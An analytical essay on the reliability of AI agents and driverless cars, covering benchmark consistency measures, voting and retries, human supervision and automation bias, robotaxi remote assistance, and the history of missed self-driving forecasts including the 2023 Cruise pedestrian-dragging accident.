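| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

Part of reliability's lag behind accuracy comes from how the two are scored. Claude 3 Haiku failed four tasks in five but scored 0.70 for reliability, partly because an agent that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent. That left later models only 0.30 to gain. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the shortfall from a perfect score fell by about three quarters for accuracy and by a little over 60% for reliability, so the two improvements are much closer than they look in the raw scores.

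An agent that always reported complete certainty would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so much of the score's rise from 0.38 to 0.84 may simply reflect more correct answers.

A more practical question is how often another success follows the first. Because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is

accuracy − (1 − outcome consistency) / 4

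where outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. For GPT-5.2 it was 0.795, so both runs succeed about 55% of the time. Dividing by its accuracy of 60.3% shows that a second success followed the first about 92% of the time. The same calculation gives 71% for Claude 3 Haiku. Both figures are somewhat too high, since a handful of runs makes an agent look more consistent than it is.

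By this measure, reliability improved considerably, but not enough for unsupervised use. If an airline had tried GPT-5.2 once on every task and then assigned it only the tasks it passed, the model would still have failed roughly one in ten of those tasks the next time.

Safety improved even more. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench tasks, and GPT-5.2 did so in 5%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across all the models.

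The results on GAIA are less encouraging. GPT-5.5 reached 62.8% accuracy, but its consistency was only 0.61, and Princeton reports that neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, while an agent on the open web can go wrong in many more ways. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can approach a task in more ways.

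The study is small given how heavily people rely on it. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so only 26 remained. Each model ran in a single software setup, and a different setup could change its reliability. Where a model allowed it, the researchers set its randomness to zero, which may make it look more consistent than it would be in use.

The final version corrects two faults in the original preprint. The old consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. Agents could also find some of GAIA's answers in a stray file or on the web. The general trend held after both corrections, but the newest OpenAI model in the study is GPT-5.5, so the results don't cover the GPT-6 models.

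### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Kelly and colleagues tested newer models. The best five averaged 86% when all sixteen answers in a group had to be right. To calculate this, the researchers ran each question six times and worked out the chance that four runs picked at random were all correct. A question that a model answered correctly five times out of six therefore counts as one third, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs leave out the wrong answer.

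The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 failed it in four tries, and a variant only if at least one model failed it. They then dropped a group if fewer than three out of four people solved its original question. An audit removed 115 of the remaining 251 groups for faults such as ambiguous pictures or wrong answers in the key.

This selection tends to lower the scores, but it distorts comparisons between models less, since 16 of the 18 models were released after the researchers had finished writing the questions. The 86% average also doesn't show that people are more consistent than the models, because each person answered the original question once and nobody measured how often a person would get all sixteen right.

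Models with similar scores on a single try can differ much more when every try must succeed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol got 97.8% and 97.3% of single tries right, but when all sixteen answers had to be right, they scored 92.4% and 86.9%. Astra was more consistent. Over four tries, it gave a mixture of right and wrong answers on only 0.4% of questions, compared with 2.6% for Sol.

### Retries and votes

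Running an agent several times can make up for inconsistency if a test or a person can recognise a correct result. Three tries would then raise the erratic agent's success rate from 80% to 99.2%, but wouldn't help the steady agent. GPT-5 would gain something, but even with a perfect checker it couldn't solve much more than two thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, because it never solved the others.

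When no checker is available, the agent can vote by answering several times and keeping the most common answer. Suppose each try is independent and there are only two possible answers. The erratic agent's success rate rises from 80% to 89.6% with three votes and 98.8% with eleven. But voting makes the more likely answer win more often, so it lowers the success rate on tasks that an agent usually gets wrong. A 40% success rate falls to 35% with three votes and 25% with eleven.

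Taking a majority vote among different models can help with this, since they may have different blind spots, but it helps less when their errors overlap. Suppose three models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. If half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, and the models give the same wrong answers to them, the majority is right only 94.2% of the time. Adding more models with the same blind spot cannot raise the group's accuracy above 95%.

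Rabanser and colleagues warn that language models share errors, partly because developers train them on much of the same data. Kelly and colleagues measured how much failures overlap. In groups of questions where at least three of the 18 models failed, the hardest variant accounted for 61% of the failures on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on variants at random. In one spatial reasoning group, 15 of the 18 models, from three companies, failed the same variant and mostly solved the other three.

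These figures probably exaggerate the overlap in ordinary use, because the researchers looked for questions that models get wrong. Models can also give different wrong answers to the same question, which wouldn't mislead a vote as badly. Still, a vote among several models is less reliable than it would be if their errors were independent, and a unanimous answer can be wrong.

Voting also has to happen before the agent acts. An airline can ask an agent five times whether a customer qualifies for a refund, but it can't pay the refund five times and keep the most common result. On a long task, five runs may produce five different pieces of work, with no obvious way to count votes.

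The other objection is that better models will make the problem disappear. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that today's agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Kelly and colleagues' results support the objection more than the agent study does. Reliability improved faster than accuracy between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Single-try errors fell by about a third, while the share of groups without sixteen correct answers fell by more than half, from 16.6% to 7.6%.

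The improvement came almost entirely from fewer mixed results. Over four tries, the share of questions the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong dropped from 3.1% to 0.4%. The share it never got right stayed at about 2%, and retries and votes can do little to fix those questions.

More reasoning time helps with some failures that voting can't fix, but it helps much less with errors of perception. A model that misreads which way an arrow points, for example, can reason at length from that mistake. On Gemini 4 Carbon, Google's flagship model, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the all-sixteen score on maths and symbol problems from 55.1% to 97.5%, but on visual questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

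## Deploying a system before it can work alone everywhere

Companies usually deploy a system before it can do a whole job unaided, giving it the part it already does well and keeping people available for the rest. This gets systems into use years earlier, but each way of doing it has a drawback. The most common arrangement, having a person supervise the system, works less well than it seems to.

### Narrowing the operating domain

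A developer can restrict a system to an operating domain, the places, conditions and kinds of case it handles best. Waymo's 2017 pilot service around Phoenix kept to well-mapped roads that the company had tested extensively, according to *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017).

Modestly restricting where and when a system operates can remove most of its failures. Suppose a car fails once in 10,000 trips on mapped streets in good weather, which make up 90% of demand, and once in 100 trips otherwise. Over 100,000 trips it would fail 109 times, and 100 of those failures would occur in the 10,000 trips outside those conditions. A company that turns those trips down adds about one nine to the car's reliability without improving the software.

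Restricting where and when a service operates loses business, and the loss can be larger than the size of the service area suggests. If the area contained 70% of the places people want to go, and the start and end of each trip were independent, only 49% of trips would both start and end inside it. Real trips are mostly local, so the true share would be higher. Weather restrictions matter too, because a customer who can't get a ride in heavy rain may still need to own a car.

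### Letting the system decline

Some hard cases look ordinary, so no rule about places or weather will exclude them. In selective prediction, the system gives each answer a confidence score and passes the case to a person when the score is below a threshold. With a stricter threshold, the system makes fewer errors but handles fewer cases. The table shows how this might work for a system that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right.

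| Cases the system handles | Its errors | Its error rate | Cases left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 850 | 20 | 2.4% | 150 |
| 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 400 |

At the strictest setting, the office's staff have to handle 400 cases. If they get 5% of them wrong, the office makes 23 errors in all, 20 by staff and three by the machine. Tightening the threshold to send staff another 100 cases would increase the total, because it would remove at most three machine errors and add about five human ones.

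If the confidence scores carried no information, the error rate would stay at 10% however many cases the system declined. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents' confidence ratings on customer service tasks were no better than chance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference that a buyer could not have predicted from accuracy alone.

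The people also get the hardest cases, where the system gives them little help. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, 46 of which the model answered correctly. One form of help from the model raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on those 46 questions, but by only 5.3 points on the 76 it got wrong, a gain that could be due to chance.

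### Remote assistance for robotaxis

A driverless car can't decline a case in the middle of a junction, so robotaxi companies keep remote staff on standby. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how this works.

Waymo's reply says that its pool of agents does not watch the cars. When the software finds a scene ambiguous, it sends a request, and an agent responds within seconds, perhaps by suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime and can reject the advice. Waymo says the car usually resolves the question before the agent answers. The software alone is responsible for avoiding collisions, because a person who has just received the request would be too slow.

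Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that if no remote staff respond, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it will make fewer cars available if its remote staff are overstretched, so the number of staff can limit the service.

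The best staffing figures from the early years come from Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In 2023 it employed one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. Gizmodo reported that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said the cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time, and that the company said a session typically occurred every four to five miles. The staffing ratio and the share of time spent receiving help imply that an assistant was busy for 30% to 80% of a shift.

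Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, half of them in the Philippines (Waymo, 2026). Each week, its fleet of more than 3,000 cars drove over 4 million miles and gave more than 400,000 paid rides. There were about 43 cars per agent on duty, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. Each ride took less than two minutes of an agent's paid time on average, so remote help adds little to the cost of a trip. Mechanics, cleaners and the staff who deal with stranded cars are an additional cost.

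These numbers don't measure how often the cars need help. If Waymo's cars had requested help as often as Cruise's did, each agent would have received a request about every 50 seconds, which is conceivable because most exchanges last seconds. Waymo says its rate of requests per mile has fallen but treats the figure as a trade secret. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says all seven companies refused to disclose their rates and argues that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy.

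If the car can wait safely for an answer, frequent requests for remote help would affect cost more than safety, but the answer can be wrong. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The software can reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the violation. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has called for federal oversight of these workers.

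Remote assistance has the same weakness as selective prediction: a car that misreads a scene with full confidence won't ask for help.

### Limiting the damage

A developer can also reduce the loss from failures by capping what the system can spend and sending anything above the cap to a person. In the earlier example, a correct result is worth 10 and a person's work is worth 4. If an uncaught error costs 1,000, the system needs a success rate of 99.4%, but if a cap limits the loss to 50, it needs only 90%. The cap has to cover the total as well as each transaction, because twenty wrong refunds of 50 also lose 1,000.

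Reversible actions work in a similar way. An agent can save an email as a draft or schedule a payment for the next day. The delay also slows down every correct action, and it only helps if somebody notices an error before the action takes effect.

With staged permissions, an agent might start with read-only access, then propose actions for a person to approve, and later act alone on small cases. By the rule of three, 300 approved proposals without an error suggest an error rate below about 1% on that kind of case, but only if the person approving them would have spotted an error.

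Most organisations seem to be at an early stage of deploying systems that can't yet work alone everywhere. A survey of 86 deployed agent systems, which *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. The quality of that supervision varies. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 69.2% of the software practitioners surveyed said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, but several interviewees said they skip the reasoning an agent displays because there is too much to read.

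### When the supervisor stops watching

Google discovered the problem with human backup in 2013. It had planned to sell a system that would drive on highways and alert the driver when the system needed help, which seemed a quick way to get to market. According to Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, Google lent test cars to employees with long commutes, who agreed to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. The videos showed them putting on makeup, fiddling with their phones and napping at up to 56 miles an hour. John Krafcik, who later ran Waymo, said it was hard for drivers to take over because "they have lost contextual awareness". Dave reports that the company gave up on shared driving a couple of days after the napping incident and worked only on cars that need no driver.

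On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a human operator as backup killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard once a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated variations.

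The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down toward it for nearly a third of the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact, whereas an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars about five months before the crash.

The investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but other operators had been inattentive too. Uber had already caught 18 others breaking its phone rules in under a year, even though it checked infrequently, and Google's testers had behaved much the same way. The NTSB concluded that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. Uber later put the second operator back and installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several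 seconds.

Controlled experiments find that people also defer to wrong advice when they are paying attention, a tendency called automation bias. A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases each to diagnose, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the drop on the faulty cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of that drop may reflect the loss of good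 advice rather than harm from bad advice.

Experience gives radiologists some protection against being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

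Warnings also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a traffic-light rating, based on three other AI models' judgement, and a reminder of ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy. Among 72 doctors, those who saw these cues together scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

Errors affected 30% to 50% of the suggestions in these experiments. Rarer errors are harder to catch. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though they knew the proportion. Taking the majority view of seven students raised the miss rate, as voting does when most answers are wrong.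 The experiment involved no AI, and the students weren't professional reviewers, but the task resembles looking for the occasional error in a good system's output.

Epping and colleagues also found a partial remedy. On a medical labelling platform, people missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the images they received feedback on were cancerous, even though cancerous images still made up 20% of the real work. A company might get a similar benefit by planting known errors in its reviewers' queue, though the reviewers would have to spend time on them.

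### Why a better system can have a worse supervisor

Checking saves less time as errors become rarer. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking every draft is better than checking none only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. If an improved system lowers the error rate from 5% to 4%, a reviewer choosing between checking every draft and checking none should stop checking. Assuming a full check catches every error, the number of errors that get through then rises from zero to four in every 100 drafts.

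That reviewer is being reasonable, because the average time lost per draft has fallen from 27 minutes to 24. The choice becomes a problem when an error actually wastes more than ten hours, or when someone other than the reviewer bears the loss, as in the model by Huang and colleagues.

In the best-known experiment on this, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, and told them how accurate their AI assistant was. Recruiters whose assistant was right 75% of the time spent longer on each application, and assessed candidates more accurately, than those whose assistant was right 85% of the time. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant when the score took account of the recruiters' confidence, but not when it counted only right and wrong decisions, so the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* overstates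 the results when it calls them "clear and striking". Recruiters with a perfect assistant did best of all, which suggests that the danger is in systems that are good enough for people to trust but still need watching.

Better software can make a partly automated car more dangerous if the driver stops paying attention. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and an alert driver catches 99% of them, so one gets through every 100,000 miles. An update then cuts the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, but the driver gets bored and catches none. Ten times as many mistakes now get through, and the software would need another tenfold improvement to make the car as safe as it was before the update. Few drivers would stop paying attention completely, but this risk is why Google preferred to skip partial automation, even though that meant having nothing to sell for years.

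Supervision can also fail when the supervisor is working hard. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that had no visible symptoms, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault.

### What counts as deployed

Forecasts often give a single date for deployment, but companies usually add one district, one type of case or one permission at a time, and each addition has its own required success rate. A 2015 prediction that driverless taxis would arrive by 2020 came true in part of the Phoenix area but almost nowhere else. In February 2026 Waymo ran cars without drivers in six American cities, but people living a few miles outside its service areas still couldn't get a ride. About 70 people stood by to advise the cars, so whether the cars count as self-driving depends on the definition.

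A forecast is easier to judge if it specifies the operating domain, the share of cases the system will handle and what the people supporting it will do. An example is "By 2030, half of taxi rides in American cities will have no driver, with at most one remote agent per 50 cars." The vaguer forecast "self-driving taxis by 2030" had already come true in Phoenix in 2020.

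## Driverless cars: the forecasts that came too early

Between 2012 and 2019, leaders of the companies developing driverless cars made several public predictions specific enough to check.

| Date | Claim | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google: people will be able to experience self-driving cars | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020 |
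| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft: fully autonomous cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla: a Tesla could drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | The drive did not happen |
| November 2017 | Dan Ammann, General Motors (GM): large-scale robotaxi launch in dense cities | 2019 | GM's Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and paid ones in June 2022 |
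| March and May 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans | "Next few years" for the Jaguars, minivans from late 2018 | About 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 |
| April 2019 | Musk: over a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 | No driverless service until 2025 |

Brin's forecast is the hardest to score. He said people could count the years "on one hand", as the Mountain View Voice (2012) reported. If a ride with a safety driver counts, Waymo's 2017 pilot in Phoenix met the deadline. At the same event, he correctly predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade.

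### What the forecasters had seen

The optimists had watched the technology improve quickly. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles over about 140 miles of desert, and the best entry got just over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, six finished a course on a closed air base, following California's traffic rules among other moving cars. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team in 2005, started Google's project, and Chris Urmson, a member of the 2007 winning team, later ran it.

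The races left out much of what makes driving hard. The 2007 course had no pedestrians, and a team had to complete it only once.

Google then took its cars onto public roads with staff at the wheel. Thrun said in a 2011 talk, quoted by steve.blog (2011), that the cars had driven 140,000 miles "and people didn't even notice". By September 2012, Google was reporting more than 300,000 miles without an accident, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012).

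By the rule of three, 300,000 miles without an accident shows only that the accident rate is below about one per 100,000 miles, which is five times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers. The cars also had help from staff during those miles. *Google’s Brin joins California Gov. Jerry Brown at driverless car law signing* (The Day, 2012) describes how they stopped and handed over control at construction zones. Brin said the fleet had gone about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention and called that "not good enough", but he wrongly expected that a few more years would be enough to fix it.

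### Where the other forecasts went wrong

Zimmer measured progress partly by speed. According to International Business Times UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars*, he expected self-driving cars on fixed routes in 2017, on any route at up to 25 miles an hour in 2018, and with full autonomy in 2021 or 2022. A slow car has more time to stop, but it still encounters the same cones, cyclists and double-parked vans. He also assumed that once the cars worked, they would handle most rides across the country within months. But Lyft sold its self-driving division to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021.

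Musk based his forecast on Tesla's hardware. Fehrenbacher (2016) reported that he said in 2016 that every car Tesla was producing had the hardware it needed to drive itself, which left only the software. The coast-to-coast trip would have been only a demonstration, much like the 1995 crossing, but Tesla confirmed that it had not taken place and rescheduled it for 2018, according to The Drive.

Fortune (2019) reported that Elon Musk expected more than a million Teslas to have self-driving technology by mid-2020, ready for Tesla to switch on with a software update. According to Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day*, he said there would be a million robotaxis "next year for sure". But the number of cars with the right computer doesn't show how often the software fails. Deccan Chronicle noted that Tesla was still telling its drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

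GM's forecast was the most carefully worded. Ammann told investors that GM would be ready in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to Reuters' *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars in US cities in 2019* (2017). He didn't say what he was measuring, but the disengagement counts that Cruise reported to California show how such an extrapolation could mislead, even though takeovers are a poor measure of safety. Cruise's test cars went about 55 miles between takeovers in 2016 and about 1,250 in 2017, a 23-fold improvement. Two more years at that pace would have meant about 660,000 miles between takeovers, further than the average American drives between reported crashes. Cruise reached about 5,200 miles in 2018 and 12,200 in 2019, when the improvement over the previous year was little more than twofold.

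Ammann was wrong about how quickly GM could turn a demonstration into a product, but he recognized how much harder the product would be. In Transport Topics' *General Motors Says Self-Driving Taxi Fleets Coming in 2019*, he called a commercial launch "perhaps 10,000 times more difficult" than driving a car around the block. If that meant 10,000 times fewer failures, it would require four more nines of reliability.

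Waymo had better evidence than anyone else. In May 2018 it was the only company running cars on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, according to FCA US (2018), the carmaker that was to supply its minivans. Waymo expected its small driverless operation to become very large quickly. In *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018), it estimated that 20,000 Jaguars could make a million trips a day, or 50 per car. In February 2026, its fleet averaged only about 19 paid rides per car per day.

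Waymo now plans to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). In California, the centre of its business, it gave about 51,000 rides a day in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Urmson's forecasts improved with experience. In 2015, when he ran Google's project, Fortune reported his suggestion that people could buy a self-driving car in about four years, while most car executives expected it to take a decade or more. By June 2019 he had founded Aurora and, according to an interview quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, expected only a few hundred or a few thousand self-driving vehicles within five years. He thought they would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere. His five-year forecast was right, since Waymo alone had several hundred cars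 in 2024.

### What took the time

Much of the remaining work was predicting what other people would do. An unprotected left turn, for example, crosses oncoming traffic without a green arrow. The car has to predict whether each approaching driver will go straight, turn or slow down, and if it waits until it is certain, it will block the junction. In June 2022 a Cruise car in San Francisco began such a turn after its software predicted that an oncoming Toyota would turn right. The Cruise car stopped partway through the turn, and the Toyota, which was speeding, went straight and hit it. Cruise then recalled the software in 80 cars.

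Emergency vehicles are harder to predict because their drivers may lawfully run a red light or use the wrong side of the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes how Cruise's cars repeatedly got in the way of emergency crews in San Francisco, which strained the company's relations with the city. In August 2023, a week after California approved an expansion of its paid service, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, injuring a passenger. The state's DMV told the company to halve its fleet.

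A car that handles both of these situations must also respond correctly after a crash. Developers can't collect many examples of post-crash situations on the road, and the car's sensors may not detect what is underneath it.

### The Cruise accident of October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in downtown San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. Koopman reconstructed what followed from reports by two firms Cruise hired, the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

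The woman crossed the Cruise car's lane first. While she was in it, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in front of the Nissan, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it had no response to that danger. The next events took less than 12 seconds:

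- 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the Nissan struck her at 21.7 miles an hour. The Cruise car's camera recorded the impact, but within a second its software stopped tracking her reliably.
- 0.78 seconds before impact, she entered the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. The software sent a braking command only half a second later.
- The car hit her at 18.6 miles an hour, and its left front wheel ran over her. It came to a stop after 1.8 seconds.
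- The software classified the crash as a side impact. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour.
- The car stopped for good 8.8 seconds after impact, because its wheel was spinning against her body and the software registered a fault in the car's movement. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

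She survived with severe injuries. Her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras the whole time, but the software did not recognise them. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, after the car had started to pull over.

Cruise called the first impact unavoidable. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane, though a human driver could not have reacted that fast. Koopman argues that the car had earlier warnings, because she had stopped in traffic a few feet away and another car had then hit her. The dragging is much harder to excuse, because Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before moving again.

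Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, called the accident an "extremely rare event". It was the first time one of the company's cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles, according to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state. But a single injury in five million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. Parts of the sequence, such as losing track of a pedestrian or moving off without knowing what the car has hit, could also recur in other accidents, even if the exact sequence never does.

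The accident resulted partly from how Cruise chose to operate its cars, not just from the difficulty of adding more nines of reliability. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) points out that Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to move. Koopman suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis blocking traffic encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly. If so, an attempt to reduce traffic blockages made this rare accident worse.

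Cruise's managers then made matters worse for the company. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed regulators the next day, but nobody mentioned it in the meetings with the DMV and the federal road safety agency. The managers planned to let a video "speak for itself", but poor internet connections may have prevented officials from seeing all of it. The company also showed journalists a clip that left out the dragging.

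The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise stopped its driverless service, recalled 950 cars and cut 24% of its staff. Vogt resigned. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no evidence that Cruise had meant to mislead officials. Smith (2024) cautioned that Cruise and GM were both the firm's clients, and that its report included nothing about GM's internal discussions. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its service. The software failure began the crisis but doesn't fully explain why the programme ended.

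### Other explanations for the delay

Regulation explains little of the delay before the first driverless services. Arizona let Waymo run cars without drivers, but the company kept a person at the wheel for most rides there in early 2020. Of its 20 million miles on public roads, only 74,000 had been driverless, VentureBeat reported. The law didn't require those drivers, so Waymo probably wasn't ready to do without them. In California, Ammann said in 2017 that he did not see regulation as an impediment to large-scale deployment. Cruise did wait nine months between its first driverless rides and its first paid ones, but it was already more than a year and a half past its 2019 target when that wait began.

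The companies had plenty of money when they made these forecasts. GM had 1,200 people working on self-driving cars in 2017. Some companies later gave up because they ran short of money, and a lack of money still limits the size of fleets. Waymo is using part of a $5 billion loan to fund its expansion. But more money for vehicles would not have helped much while each vehicle still needed a driver.

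Sensor cost matters more for fleet size than for the first launch. In 2017 GM was paying $20,000 for each long-range lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and hoped to cut the price to $300. Five of them would have cost $100,000, but GM expected each robotaxi to earn several hundred thousand dollars over its lifetime. Tesla avoided the expense by relying on cameras and radar, but it also missed its dates.

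Company leaders were promoting their products, which helps explain why the published dates were so early. Ammann was speaking to investors, and Tesla had been selling a feature called "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. Investors seem to have doubted some of this, since Tesla's shares fell 3.9% around the time of Musk's 2019 presentation. But promotion can't explain why the cars took so long.

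Simple optimism is harder to rule out, because people underestimate how long all sorts of large projects will take. Musk conceded in 2019 that his promises were "sometimes" late, according to Autocar's *Elon Musk claims Tesla will have robotaxis on roads by 2020*. But if general optimism were the whole explanation, the demonstrations should have been late too, and apart from Tesla's cross-country drive, they mostly weren't. Google's cars were handling ordinary traffic by 2011, and Waymo was running some cars without drivers by 2018. The ability to do this routinely with nobody at the wheel came later than forecast.

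Reliability therefore best explains most of the delay before the first driverless services opened to the public. It explains less of the gap between the 82,000 vehicles Waymo talked about in 2018 and the 4,000 it has now, because funding, vehicle costs and permits also limit how fast a working service can grow.

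## Driverless cars since 2024: was the pessimism overdone?

By 2022 the missed dates had made many observers pessimistic. That October, Bloomberg Businessweek ran a long article by Max Chafkin headlined "Even After $100 Billion, Self-Driving Cars Are Going Nowhere". Waymo had by then been giving driverless rides to the public in Phoenix for two years. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, and California had just barred its cars from freeways. The pessimists' various claims have not all turned out the same way.

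### What the pessimists claimed

The most sweeping claim was that a car needs something like human intelligence to drive unsupervised. Chafkin reported that many leading AI researchers thought rote learning would never be enough, and that self-driving needed a breakthrough to give computers human-like intuition.

Some expected robotaxis to remain pilot projects for decades. Chafkin suggested that Google's engineers might spend the rest of their lives testing cars around San Francisco and Phoenix. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every January since. He predicted that before 2032 no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area.

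Koopman doubted in 2018 that finding and fixing failures on the road would ever make the cars safe enough.

Others thought the business could not make money. Anthony Levandowski, an early engineer on Google's car project, told Chafkin that the combined revenue of all the robotaxi and robot truck companies was probably closer to zero than to a million dollars. Karpathy argued more mildly in his October 2025 interview with Patel that there were so few Waymos because they were not yet economical. He also said that the companies had partly moved human drivers out of sight instead of removing them.

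Finally, many doubted that the cars would work everywhere. Brooks did not expect driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village in New York before 2035. Even Urmson expected it to take 30 to 50 years for the cars to work everywhere.

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) writes that he won a 2010 bet with his friend Ryan Avent about the future of autonomous vehicles. He doesn't give the terms there, so his win doesn't help us judge these claims.

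### Growth since 2024

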